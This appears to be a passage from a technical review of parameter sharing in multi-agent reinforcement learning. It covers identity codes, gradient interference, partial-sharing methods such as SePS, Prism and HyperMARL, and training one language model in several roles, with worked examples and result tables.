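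Agents that share a reward are not necessarily interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, define two agents as the same type if some relabelling that exchanges them preserves the value of every joint policy. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the first agent's choice as their reward. The agents are of different types because only the first agent's choice affects the reward.

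Yet a shared policy is optimal in that example, since both agents can choose 1. In the XOR game, the agents are of the same type, but sharing a policy halves the reward. Interchangeability therefore does not determine whether agents can share a policy, which also depends on whether the best joint action requires different choices and whether the agents' observations tell them apart.

### How agent indication restores the optimum

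If no two agents can ever receive the same observation, a single policy can reproduce any set of separate policies. Terry and colleagues prove this by constructing the policy. For each observation, it uses the action probabilities of the only agent that could have received it, and gives probability zero to actions unavailable to that agent.

Agent indication replaces agent i's observation ω with the pair (ω, i), so no two agents can receive the same input. The rest of the game is unchanged. In the XOR game, the shared policy can then choose 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 and earn the full reward. Training may still fail to find this policy if the agents' updates conflict.

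Fu and colleagues compared separate policies, a shared policy with identity codes, and a shared policy without them in a game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. One has to step aside for the other. The shared policy without codes scored −0.64, while the other two methods both scored −0.48, the best possible. They also tested all three methods on StarCraft maps. The table gives median win rates over six training runs for four of these maps, two with teams of a single unit type and two with mixed teams.

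| Map | Team | Shared, no codes | Shared, with codes | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | One type | 35% | 89% | 44% |
| 6h_vs_8z | One type | 80% | 88% | 11% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Mixed | 42% | 84% | 38% |
| MMM2 | Mixed | 92% | 91% | 13% |

Chen and colleagues classify StarCraft maps as homogeneous only if all the units on a team are of one type. Yet identity codes helped most on the 5m_vs_6m map, which has one unit type, and made no difference on the mixed MMM2 map. Units see only part of the battlefield, so the theorem does not strictly apply even to a team of one type. In mixed teams, observations include unit types, which may already give the shared policy enough information about each unit's role. The separate networks could also represent every solution, but they did badly on the maps with more agents, which Fu and colleagues attribute to model size.

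### The price of numbering the agents

A policy that depends on agent numbers has no defined behaviour for a new agent, because that agent has no code. An engineer could lengthen the code, but the weights for the new entry would be untrained. Giving the new agent an existing number would make the policy treat it as the agent that already has that number.

*Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph et al., 2024) measured this loss in performance by training shared policies on five teams of four robots. In one task, robots with different carrying capacities deliver lumber and concrete. In the other, robots with different sensing ranges form a connected network that covers as much ground as possible. Some policies received each robot's ID number, and others received its capabilities, such as its carrying capacity.

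On the training teams, policies given the robots' capabilities and policies given their ID numbers earned similar returns in the delivery task. In the sensor task, a simple network that received only the robot's own sensing range did worse than the others. When the researchers regrouped the training robots into new teams of three, four or five, the policies with capabilities did better in both tasks, although every robot kept its old number. The numbered policies had probably learned behaviour specific to individual robots. The researchers could not test the numbered policies with entirely new robots because there was "no trivial way to assign IDs to the new robots". *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) also describes policies based on numbers as unable to generalise to unseen robots.

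The policies that were given the robots' capabilities could control the new robots without further training. In the sensor task, robots that also communicated their capabilities to one another did best. The new robots differed only in the values of one or two known capabilities, so the experiment is not evidence that a policy could handle a new kind of capability.

If a shared policy identifies robots by their capabilities, two robots with the same carrying capacity and the same view of the site give it the same input. The policy again cannot send one for lumber and the other for concrete, except by chance. Identifying robots by number would let the policy tell them apart, but the policy would not transfer to a third robot.

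One way to distinguish identical agents without permanent numbers is to let them act in sequence. In the auto-regressive policies of Fu and colleagues, each agent observes the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. In the XOR game, the second agent can then choose the opposite of the first agent's action, even if both use the same weights. Fu and colleagues tested these policies on a four-agent version in which every agent must choose a different action. The auto-regressive policy learned all 24 winning combinations, while separate policies settled on one. However, agents must communicate their actions at every step, and training is slower, particularly with many agents.

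## Conflicting gradients and partial sharing

Identity codes let one network represent a different policy for every agent, but training may still fail to find those policies. Every agent's experience changes the same weights, and a change that helps one agent can harm another, a problem called gradient interference. Unlike non-stationarity, which arises in the environment, gradient interference arises inside the network. Two traffic lights in separate towns can interfere with each other if they share weights, even if no car ever travels between them.

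### Updates that cancel

Suppose lights A and B are in separate towns and share a network with only two weights, currently (1, 0). A's gradient, the direction that would raise A's return fastest, is (3, 1), and B's is (−2, 1). The shared update adds them, giving (1, 2). For a small step, an agent's return changes by roughly the step size times the dot product of the update and that agent's gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the effects are:

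| Source of the update | Change in A's return | Change in B's return |
|---|---|---|
| A's experience | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| B's experience | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Both, added together | +0.05 | 0.00 |

B gains nothing from this step, although training a separate network on its own experience would have raised its return by 0.05. Researchers usually measure the conflict by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is −5/(√10 × √5), or about −0.71.

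Training can also stop at a poor policy. If the gradients were (3, 1) and (−3, −1), their sum would be zero and the weights would not move, even though either agent could still improve. Some distant setting of the weights might suit both agents, but a zero gradient gives no direction toward it.

Sharing parameters usually helped in the benchmarks of Papoudakis and colleagues, so interference does not always outweigh the benefit of pooling experience. Interference matters most when agents need to behave differently.

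### Three colours are enough

Christianos and colleagues tested this with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a colour and earns more the closer it gets to the landmark of that colour, but it cannot see its own colour or anyone else's. Separate networks learn the task easily because each one only has to guide its agent to one landmark. A shared network without identity codes learns to send every agent to a compromise position between the landmarks. Adding the codes gives the shared network all the information it needs to send each agent to the right landmark.

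The researchers trained ten agents with one to eight colours, in a version of the task where each colour group also has its own kind of observation. The shared network with codes did much worse with as few as three colours. To test whether the network, with about 18,000 parameters, was too small for several behaviours, the researchers widened its two layers as they added colours, from 128 units each for one colour to 401 for eight, so that the parameter count grew in proportion to the number of colours. The wider networks also failed to learn the task.

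Christianos and colleagues conclude that the agents' updates interfered with one another. They inferred this by ruling out network size and did not measure the gradients.

### Mixing identity with observation

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured them in *HyperMARL*, using two simple games for n agents with n actions each. In the specialisation game, an agent earns 1 if nobody else picks its action, and 1/k if k agents pick it. In the synchronisation game, an agent earns 1/(n − k + 1) if k agents pick its action, so the full reward of 1 requires everyone to agree. Each game lasts ten steps, and all agents observe everyone's previous actions. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

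| Agents | Specialise: separate | Specialise: shared | Specialise: shared with codes | Synchronise: separate | Synchronise: shared | Synchronise: shared with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The shared network with codes ranked second of the three methods in both games. With 16 agents, it earned a fifth as much reward as separate networks when the agents had to differ, and about half as much as a shared network without codes when they had to agree.

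Tessera and colleagues then removed the observation, so the shared policy received only the identity code. This raised the reward in the specialisation game for every team size. The cosine similarity between the agents' gradients was negative with the observation and close to zero without it. They conclude that the common practice of feeding identity and observation into the network together makes interference worse.

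Part of this result follows from the design. An identity code has a single 1 in a different position for each agent, so an agent with no other input uses its own set of first-layer weights, and gradients for different weights cannot conflict. Removing the observation also does no harm in this game because agents can solve it by always choosing different fixed actions, but few real tasks allow this. Still, the result locates the conflict in the shared weights that process the observation. It also fits the one-step version of the game, where there is nothing to observe and the network with codes stayed near the optimum as the team grew.

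### Exploration and cooperation

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute a failure to a shared network, but the evidence that interference caused it is weaker. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one defects, it earns 1 + D and the other earns −D. One Q-network controls all the agents and receives five bits, which are the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours.

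The agents choose actions partly at random, with less randomness as training proceeds. Cooperation in the final test dropped steadily as Weng and Lee increased either D or the amount of early exploration. The network's learned values stayed within normal bounds, but its values for cooperating and defecting became almost equal. Larger networks cooperated more when there was little exploration, but not when there was a lot.

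Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to conflicting signals from many agents that one network of fixed capacity cannot reconcile. However, capacity is unlikely to be the limit, because five bits allow only 32 observations, so the network has to learn just 64 values, and its hidden layer has 96 units. They also did not measure whether the agents' gradients conflicted.

A simpler explanation is that exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate. With D = 0.25, defecting earns an agent 0.25 more at each step whether its neighbour cooperates or defects. Cooperating can earn more overall only if neighbours respond to it later, and the more randomly they act, the weaker that response is. Weng and Lee reject a change in incentives as the cause because cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed fixed. But how much an agent gains from cooperating also depends on how its neighbours behave, which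 exploration changes.

They also divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own Q-network, and found the highest D at which cooperation stayed above a set level. As exploration increased, this threshold fell steadily for the single network but partly recovered for the groups. They take this as evidence that sharing across the whole population causes the collapse. But they required 55% cooperation for the single network and only 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Reducing sharing therefore did not make the population more cooperative.

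Adding the current level of exploration and the progress of training to each observation worked better. With both signals, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased, while either signal alone helped only in some conditions. This suggests that drift was part of the problem, since the best action for the same five bits can differ between early and late training. Sharing the whole network had not removed this drift.

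### One network for each group

The first family of remedies gives each group of similar agents its own network. Christianos and colleagues' method, selective parameter sharing or SePS, forms the groups before reinforcement learning begins:

1. All agents act at random while the method records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder converts each agent's number into an embedding, and a decoder uses this embedding, together with the agent's current observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward.
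3. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar embeddings, and each group trains one policy.

The decoder can identify an agent only from its embedding, so the embedding has to capture whatever makes that agent's observations or rewards different. The groups matched the true agent types in every environment and training run, even though no agent could observe its own type. The table gives the best returns, summed over all agents, where higher is better.

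| Task | Agents | Separate | SePS | One network with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 colours | 15 | −190 | −180 | −221 |
| Landmarks, 3 colours, different observations | 15 | −188 | −190 | −293 |
| Landmarks, 5 colours, different observations | 30 | −398 | −374 | −948 |
| Warehouse, 2 types of robot | 16 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| StarCraft map MMM2, 3 types of unit | 10 | 72 | 179 | 168 |

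In the landmark tasks, SePS did about as well as separate networks, and the single network fell further behind when the groups had different observations. In the warehouse, where rewards are rare, the separate networks learned almost nothing, while groups of eight robots pooled enough experience to learn. On the StarCraft map, the difference between SePS and the single network was within the variation between runs. In a landmark task with 200 agents, SePS needed four networks, while training 200 separate ones was not feasible.

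SePS cannot separate agents that face the same transitions and rewards but should take different roles. The two agents in the XOR game get identical rewards when they act at random, so SePS would put them in one group, and their shared policy would still earn half the optimum. It also misses differences that emerge only once agents no longer act at random.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regroup agents during training. Their method, HetDPS, learns a model of each agent's observations, transitions and rewards from recent experience, then measures the distances between these models. It groups agents with similar models, and each group shares a network. After a set number of updates, it measures the distances again and matches the new groups to the old ones to decide which network each group inherits.

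HetDPS scored best or close to best on every landmark and StarCraft task, compared with methods including SePS, Kaleidoscope, separate networks and full sharing. The measured differences between agents matched the colours in the landmark tasks. In StarCraft they matched the unit types on two hard maps but often not on easier ones, and on one easy map the agents became more alike. Unit type is therefore an unreliable guide to which agents should share a network. However, if training starts with full sharing, HetDPS would still measure no difference between the XOR agents.

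HetDPS trains at 71% of the speed of full sharing, and separate networks train at 95%. Hu and colleagues used the same settings for all tasks, and they also tested intervals between measurements from 20 to 2,000 updates. Varying the interval changed average rewards by less than 1% in the tasks with 30 agents, but by almost a fifth in the smallest task.

### Separating parts of a network

A finer approach gives agents separate copies of only the weights on which their gradients conflict. In the two-weight example, the gradients for lights A and B conflict on the first weight (3 against −2) but agree on the second. If each light had its own copy of the first weight, A's copy would rise by 3 steps and B's would fall by 2, while the shared second weight would rise by 2.

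Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GradPS*, apply this idea to neurons. They call a neuron "futile" if conflicts between agents cancel its updates. GradPS makes several clones of each futile neuron and assigns each clone to a group of agents that conflict little with one another. The agents share all other neurons. Qin and colleagues report that GradPS learned diverse policies and performed well while pooling experience within each group. Tessera and colleagues point out that GradPS needs a preset number of groups and a threshold for how much conflict to tolerate.

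*HPS* instead separates changes in a weight vector's length from changes in its direction, and finds that agents largely agree about direction but disagree about length. The two lights illustrate this pattern. Their weights are (1, 0), so changing the first weight changes the vector's length, and changing the second turns it. HPS therefore shares the direction and lets agents have separate lengths.

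Kaleidoscope shares one network but gives each agent a learned mask that switches off some of the network's weights, so each agent uses a different sub-network. The training objective also rewards agents for using different parts of the network. The masks need a lot of memory, because a layer with a million weights needs a million extra numbers for every agent. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) calculated in *Prism* that, in a robot-swimming task, the masks take up 66% of memory with two agents, 94% with 16 and over 99% with 128.

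Their alternative, Prism, masks a much shorter list of numbers. Any weight matrix W can be written as

```
W = U · diag(s) · Vᵀ
```

The columns of U and V define a set of simple patterns, and the singular values s determine how strongly each pattern contributes. Prism trains U, V and s directly. All agents share the patterns, and each agent has its own mask on some of the singular values:

```
mask_i = max(0, s / s_max − threshold_i)
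```

Suppose three patterns have singular values of 4, 2 and 1. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If agent A's thresholds are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, subtracting them and setting negative results to zero gives the mask (0.8, 0, 0.15). Multiplying by this mask changes A's singular values to 3.2, 0 and 0.15. If agent B's thresholds are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, its singular values become 1.2, 0.8 and 0. A relies mainly on the first pattern, while B uses the first two. Another 50% to 60% of the singular values have no masks, so all agents use them identically.

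For a layer of 64 × 64 weights and 100 agents, masking every weight requires 413,696 numbers in total, while Prism requires at most 14,656. In the swimming task, Prism's masks took up 0.2% of memory with two agents, 8% with 128 and 15% with 1,024.

Across five seeds per task, Kim and colleagues found that Prism matched or outperformed the alternatives, including Kaleidoscope, on several simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents. It was also competitive in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where agents can mostly behave alike. Like Kaleidoscope, Prism includes a term that rewards agents for being different. Removing this term substantially hurt performance on the robot tasks, so the masks did not produce enough specialisation by themselves.

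*Low-Rank Agent-Specific Adaptation (LoRASA) for Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Kapoor and Sun, 2025) starts from a shared policy and adds a small correction for each agent to every layer. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer of 128 × 128 weights, a 128 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 128 matrix have 1,024 entries in total, compared with 16,384 for a separate copy of the layer.

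### Generating each agent's weights

HyperMARL shares a network that produces the agents' policies. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Here it receives an agent's embedding and returns the weights of that agent's policy, which then receives only the observation. Identity and observation therefore never enter the same layer together. The gradient for the hypernetwork's weights is

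```
gradient = Σ_i J_i · Z_i
```

Z_i is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i, averaged over its experience. J_i describes how the hypernetwork's weights affect agent i's policy weights, and depends on the agent's embedding but not on anything the agent observed. Noise from each agent's experience is therefore averaged before the agents' contributions mix. The agents can still interfere with each other, because the products J_i · Z_i can point in opposing directions and cancel when summed. In the specialisation game, however, Tessera and colleagues measured less conflict in the hypernetwork than in a shared network with codes.

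The simplest hypernetwork, a single linear layer with an identity code as input, stores a row of policy weights for each agent and adds a row common to all. Without the common row it would be a set of separate networks, so it unsurprisingly matched separate networks in a task where four agents must each collect a different piece of food. A deeper hypernetwork, which shares more than a common row across agents, also matched them. Shared networks with identity codes as input did worse, even when the researchers widened them to have as many parameters as HyperMARL.

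The deeper version also did well on a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents, where it outperformed a shared actor and matched methods with separate actors, including HAPPO. Feeding the observation into the hypernetwork together with the embedding worsened results on both the humanoid and the food task. This is the best evidence that separating the two inputs matters, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

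HyperMARL can also learn uniform behaviour. The agents' embeddings start out perpendicular, with an average cosine distance of 1. Training on a navigation task reduced the distance to 0.88 when all agents had the same goal, but left it at about 1 when their goals differed. In a StarCraft-like battle with 20 agents, the best HyperMARL setting won 45% of the time and the best shared network 42%, a difference within the margin of error. But HyperMARL was sensitive to its settings. At the learning rate of its best setting, it won between 9% and 38% of the time with other embedding and hypernetwork sizes. It also needs more parameters than separate networks when there are few agents, though the number hardly grows with team size.

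### New agents and new tasks

Separate parts raise the same problem as identity codes, because an agent that joins after training has none.

| Method | Separate part | What a new agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| SePS | One network per group | A group, from its known type or from recorded experience |
| HetDPS | One network per group | A group, from newly measured differences |
| GradPS | Clones of some neurons | A choice of clones |
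| Kaleidoscope | A mask over the weights | A full mask |
| Prism | A mask over some singular values | A short list of thresholds |
| HyperMARL | An embedding | A new embedding |

Choosing a group is the easiest of these if the designer knows the agent's type. A new robot that carries red shelves could immediately use the network for red shelves. Prism and HyperMARL would need training, though perhaps not much, because an engineer could freeze the shared parameters and adjust only a few others. The new agent would then be adapting to the team through training, which is a weaker result than zero-shot transfer.

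These are inferences from the designs. Christianos, Tessera, Kim, Hu and their colleagues tested their methods on the agents and tasks used in training, so their results are not evidence about new agents. The same agents could in principle keep their groups, masks or embeddings in a new environment, but the papers do not test that either. A mask tied to a unit type, which Kim and colleagues used in StarCraft, is at least defined for another unit of that type.

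Avoiding interference can conflict with handling new agents. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* describes a hypernetwork that aims for zero-shot transfer by using descriptions of what each robot can do instead of its number. According to Tessera and colleagues, the hypernetwork also receives the robot's observation, the combination that made HyperMARL perform worse. The methods address different tasks, so it is unclear whether robots with known capabilities would interfere in the same way.

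The separate parts of a partially shared model can be chosen according to the situation instead of being assigned to particular agents. For example, the traffic controller CROSS chooses among its experts based on the traffic at an intersection, so a new signal can use them immediately.

Tasks can also interfere with one another. *A Multitask-Based Transfer Framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model on several tasks and reports that such a model may fail on other tasks because the gradients conflict. It changes the update instead of the network, choosing a direction that has a positive dot product with every task's gradient and improves all tasks at a consistent rate. For the two lights, the summed update (1, 2) has a dot product of 5 with A's gradient and 0 with B's. The update (0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each, so both lights improve equally,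 though A improves more slowly than with the summed update.

The method outperformed its baselines in StarCraft and a football simulator. Its rule protects only the training tasks, because an unseen task contributes no gradient. The rule also has no solution when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, such as (3, 1) and (−3, −1). No small change to the shared weights can then improve both tasks, so they need at least one separate weight.

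## One language model trained in several roles

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text in its prompt, and its action is the text it generates. Developers often build a system from several roles, such as a planner, a coder and a checker, each with its own instructions. When they train these roles by reinforcement learning, they face the same choice between full, partial and no parameter sharing.

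### Assembling the shared update

*UnityMAS-O* turns this choice into an explicit setting, a function φ that assigns each role to a model. When a role acts, the software sends the request to the assigned model. It then stores the text, the situation in which the model wrote it and the role's reward in that model's buffer. Leaving out the clipping of proximal policy optimisation, the update for model m is

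```
g_m = Σ_(roles v with φ(v) = m) Σ_(t when v acts) A_(v,t) · ∇ ln π_m(y_(v,t) | s_t, v)
```

Here y_(v,t) is the text that role v wrote at step t, s_t is the state of the work at that step, and A_(v,t) is the advantage, computed from that role's own rewards. The outer sum covers every role under full sharing and has a single term when each role has its own model.

In each round of the framework's programming workflow, a planner and a coder produce a program and a tool runs tests on it. There are up to three rounds, and a reflector comments between them. Suppose the program passes 40% of the tests after the first round, 70% after the second and all of them after the third. The first planner and coder outputs each receive a reward of 0.4. Each later output receives the improvement in pass rate it contributed to, which is 0.3 in both later rounds. The episode stores three outputs from the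 planner, three from the coder and two from the reflector. A shared model would learn from all eight, while separate models would each learn only from their own role's outputs.

When one model plays several roles, training can reinforce one role's actions and discourage another's in the same episode. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) trains one model both to search for documents and to answer from them, and sums the two losses. The searcher earns a reward of 1 if the documents are sufficient and the answerer does not abstain. The answerer earns 1 for a correct answer from sufficient documents, or for abstaining when they are insufficient. If the documents are sufficient but the answer is wrong, the update makes the searches more likely and the answer less likely.

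### Shared and role-specific models compared

*UnityMAS-O* compares full with partial parameter sharing in one experiment, on the five-role search system from *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, with a single run of each. At 3 billion parameters per model, the fully shared version reached a score of 0.522 on multi-step questions, and a version with four models reached 0.529 slightly sooner. The four-model version is called independent, but its planner and answerer shared a model.

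*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. It adapted group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. In a team, prompts differ between roles and turns, so responses to different prompts should not share an average. If a tester usually earns 0.9 and a coder 0.2, a common average of 0.55 makes nearly every test look good and nearly every program look bad. *Stronger-MAS* therefore samples four responses at each turn and compares them only with one another.

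They trained two-role teams of Qwen3 models on puzzles, coding and mathematics. In coding, for example, one role writes programs and the other writes tests. Both versions started from the same base model, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | 1.7 billion, shared | 1.7 billion, per role | 8 billion, shared | 8 billion, per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
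| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Route planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (coding) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

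Role-specific models did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and the shared model did better in four. Zhao and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on the task, because writing programs and writing tests are distinct skills, whereas both mathematics roles require reasoning, so training on one role's data can help the other. The coding results fit this explanation better than the mathematics results, where the larger shared model did worse than the role-specific models on both AIME contests.

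The AIME results are too noisy to settle the matter. Each year's contest has 30 problems, so the difference between 16.7% and 13.3% is a single problem. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar comparison on the same 8-billion-parameter model, using a different training algorithm. On AIME 2024, its shared model scored 54.8 and its separate models scored 44.6, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' result. On OlympiadBench, the scores were almost the same, at 59.3 and 59.0.

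Zhao and colleagues also swapped the two trained models between roles in the route-planning task, and accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, so the models had learned different jobs. The shared model learned both jobs with one set of weights and also solved 96% of the problems.

### Each role's weight in the update

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, investigated why a shared model can fall behind. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, at three model sizes. In their voting team, three voters answer a question independently and an aggregator gives the final answer. "Separate" means that the voters share one adapter (a small trainable add-on) and the aggregator has another, both on the same frozen base model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each run's best checkpoint.

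| Task | Parameters | Separate adapters | One shared adapter | Single model trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.6 billion | 28.5 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 billion | 50.9 | 46.5 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics | 4 billion | 68.2 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| Code | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Code | 1.7 billion | 18.9 | 16.7 | 19.4 |
| Code | 4 billion | 32.2 | 29.7 | 33.3 |

The shared adapter did worse than the separate ones in every row, and on mathematics the gap grew with model size. Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once and treat differences below about two points as ties.

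Zeng and colleagues trace the gap to the way the training code averages each output's loss over its own tokens, the word fragments that the model writes. Suppose a voter writes 2,500 tokens and the aggregator 100. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, averaging would shrink the voter's gradient to 1/50 of a single token's and the aggregator's to only 1/10. The aggregator's gradient on the shared weights would then be five times as large as a voter's, and the voters would learn slowly. When Zeng and colleagues changed the weighting of the roles, the shared adapter learned as fast as the separate ones and peaked as high. The gap therefore came largely from a training setting, and one adapter could hold both skills.

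Like the separate adapters, the reweighted version could lose accuracy after reaching its peak. The voters' adapter took three optimiser steps per training step, one for each voter, and could drift. Merging the three steps delayed the decline. Comparisons of shared and separate models can therefore also reflect differences in how many optimiser steps each role's weights take.

The most telling control used a single model that had learned only to answer questions on its own. Zeng and colleagues placed it in every role of the untrained team, so the roles shared all their parameters but the model had no training in them. It matched or beat both the trained voting team and a team with an orchestrator, three workers and a synthesiser.

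Only one kind of team beat this control, and only with separate adapters. In that team, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back for revision. At 1.7 billion parameters, the team solved 57.6% of mathematics problems, against 49.9% for a single response from the model trained alone. The evaluator learned to return answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to complete them. At the larger sizes, allowing the single model a longer response closed most of the gap, so much of the team's advantage came from being able to write more.

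### Self-play across games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both sides of games in which the two players' rewards add up to zero, whereas the roles in the teams above work towards a common result. The games are tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game. The prompt specifies which player the model is. The two players' updates do not cancel, because each reward multiplies the gradient of that player's own moves. After a win, the winner's moves become more likely and the loser's less likely.

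A single average reward is always zero, so it would be useless as a baseline. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each role in each game and subtract it from that player's reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

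After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, that were not used in training. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
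| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models. It also beat training against fixed opponents. A model trained against random moves collapsed, and models trained against a fixed language model improved until they learned to exploit it. It therefore seems to matter that the opponent keeps improving. However, Liu and colleagues did not train a separate model for each player, so the results cannot show whether the opponent also had to share the learner's weights.

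The gains were large for the three base models, which had only been trained to continue text, and small for the two that had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Self-play probably drew out skills the models had learned in pretraining more than it taught them new mathematics.

Training on three games instead of one helped only slightly. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 on the benchmarks after training on Kuhn Poker alone and 44.5 after training on all three games. Liu and colleagues also report that the three-game model won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the best single-game model won 52.9%. But the three-game model had trained on half of the six games in that average. On the three games that no model had trained on, the three-game model won 71.8% on average, the single-game models between 68.5% and 69.4%, and an instruction-tuned model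 without this training 66.1%.

### When splitting a task helps

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* approaches the choice through learning theory. It asks how many samples are enough to come within ε of the best possible average reward, with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

```
one model for the whole task:           d / ε²
K agents with independent subtasks:     max_i d_i / ε²
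K agents, each building on the last:    K² · Σ_i d_i / ε²
```

where d is the effective dimension of the single model's trainable weights and d_i that of agent i's. The factor K² appears because early mistakes propagate, so each agent has to be accurate to within ε/K.

If three roles build on one another and each has its own model as large as a single model doing the whole task, the bound is 9 × 3 = 27 times the single model's. If all three share one model, its weights count only once and the bound drops to 9 times, which is still larger than the single model's. The team would have a smaller bound only if its combined effective dimension were below a ninth of the single model's. If the subtasks are independent, only the largest agent counts, so three full-size models have the same bound as one shared model of that size. With either separate or shared models, whether splitting the task helps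 depends on how dependent the subtasks are on one another.

These are upper bounds, so a higher one does not prove that a team needs more data. The point about sharing comes from a discussion in an appendix and has no theorem or experiment of its own. A small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with the main result. Two agents learned faster than one when each solved an unrelated arithmetic problem, and slower when one reasoned and the other wrote the answer. However, each agent had its own model, so the test did not cover sharing. The analysis also assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution, so it does not account for non-stationarity.

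### What carries over from small networks

Role prompts serve as agent indication. *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026) runs a main agent, several workers and a summariser on one model, and distinguishes them only by role markers in the input, including a number for each worker. Even with these markers, the workers copied one another until the designers prevented each worker from reading the others' text.

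The general conditions for sharing look similar too. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which is not about language models, compares one policy with several for tasks with distinct phases. A single policy does better when the phases call for similar behaviour or data is limited, and separate policies do better when the phases differ and each has enough data. This matches Zhao and colleagues' explanation of coding and mathematics. *ExRole* (2026) also uses partial sharing. It derives roles from records of earlier teamwork, much as selective parameter sharing derives groups, and uses the roles to activate different parts of one shared adapter.

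Language models trained together also face the problem that each model's partners change as they learn. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods train every language model in a team on one unchanged team reward, and some train only the planner and freeze the workers. Freezing the workers makes the planner's environment stationary, as a fixed timer at light B does for light A.

The argument from data for sharing parameters applies poorly to language models. Unlike a small network with random weights, Zeng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved 46% of the mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, so every role had successes to learn from. In *UnityMAS-O*, a two-role team of 0.5-billion-parameter models started with a score of only 0.022 on simple factual questions, but training a separate model for each role still raised it to 0.445.

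Separate roles are also less distinct in language models, since Zeng and colleagues' roles shared a frozen base model and Zhao and colleagues' started as identical copies. The comparisons used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and a larger model may have more capacity for several roles.

Prompts have a clear advantage over identity codes because a pretrained model can read the description of a new role and attempt it immediately. It may still not work well with teammates trained for other roles. Zhao and colleagues' results with swapped models suggest that reinforcement learning can narrow what a model does well.
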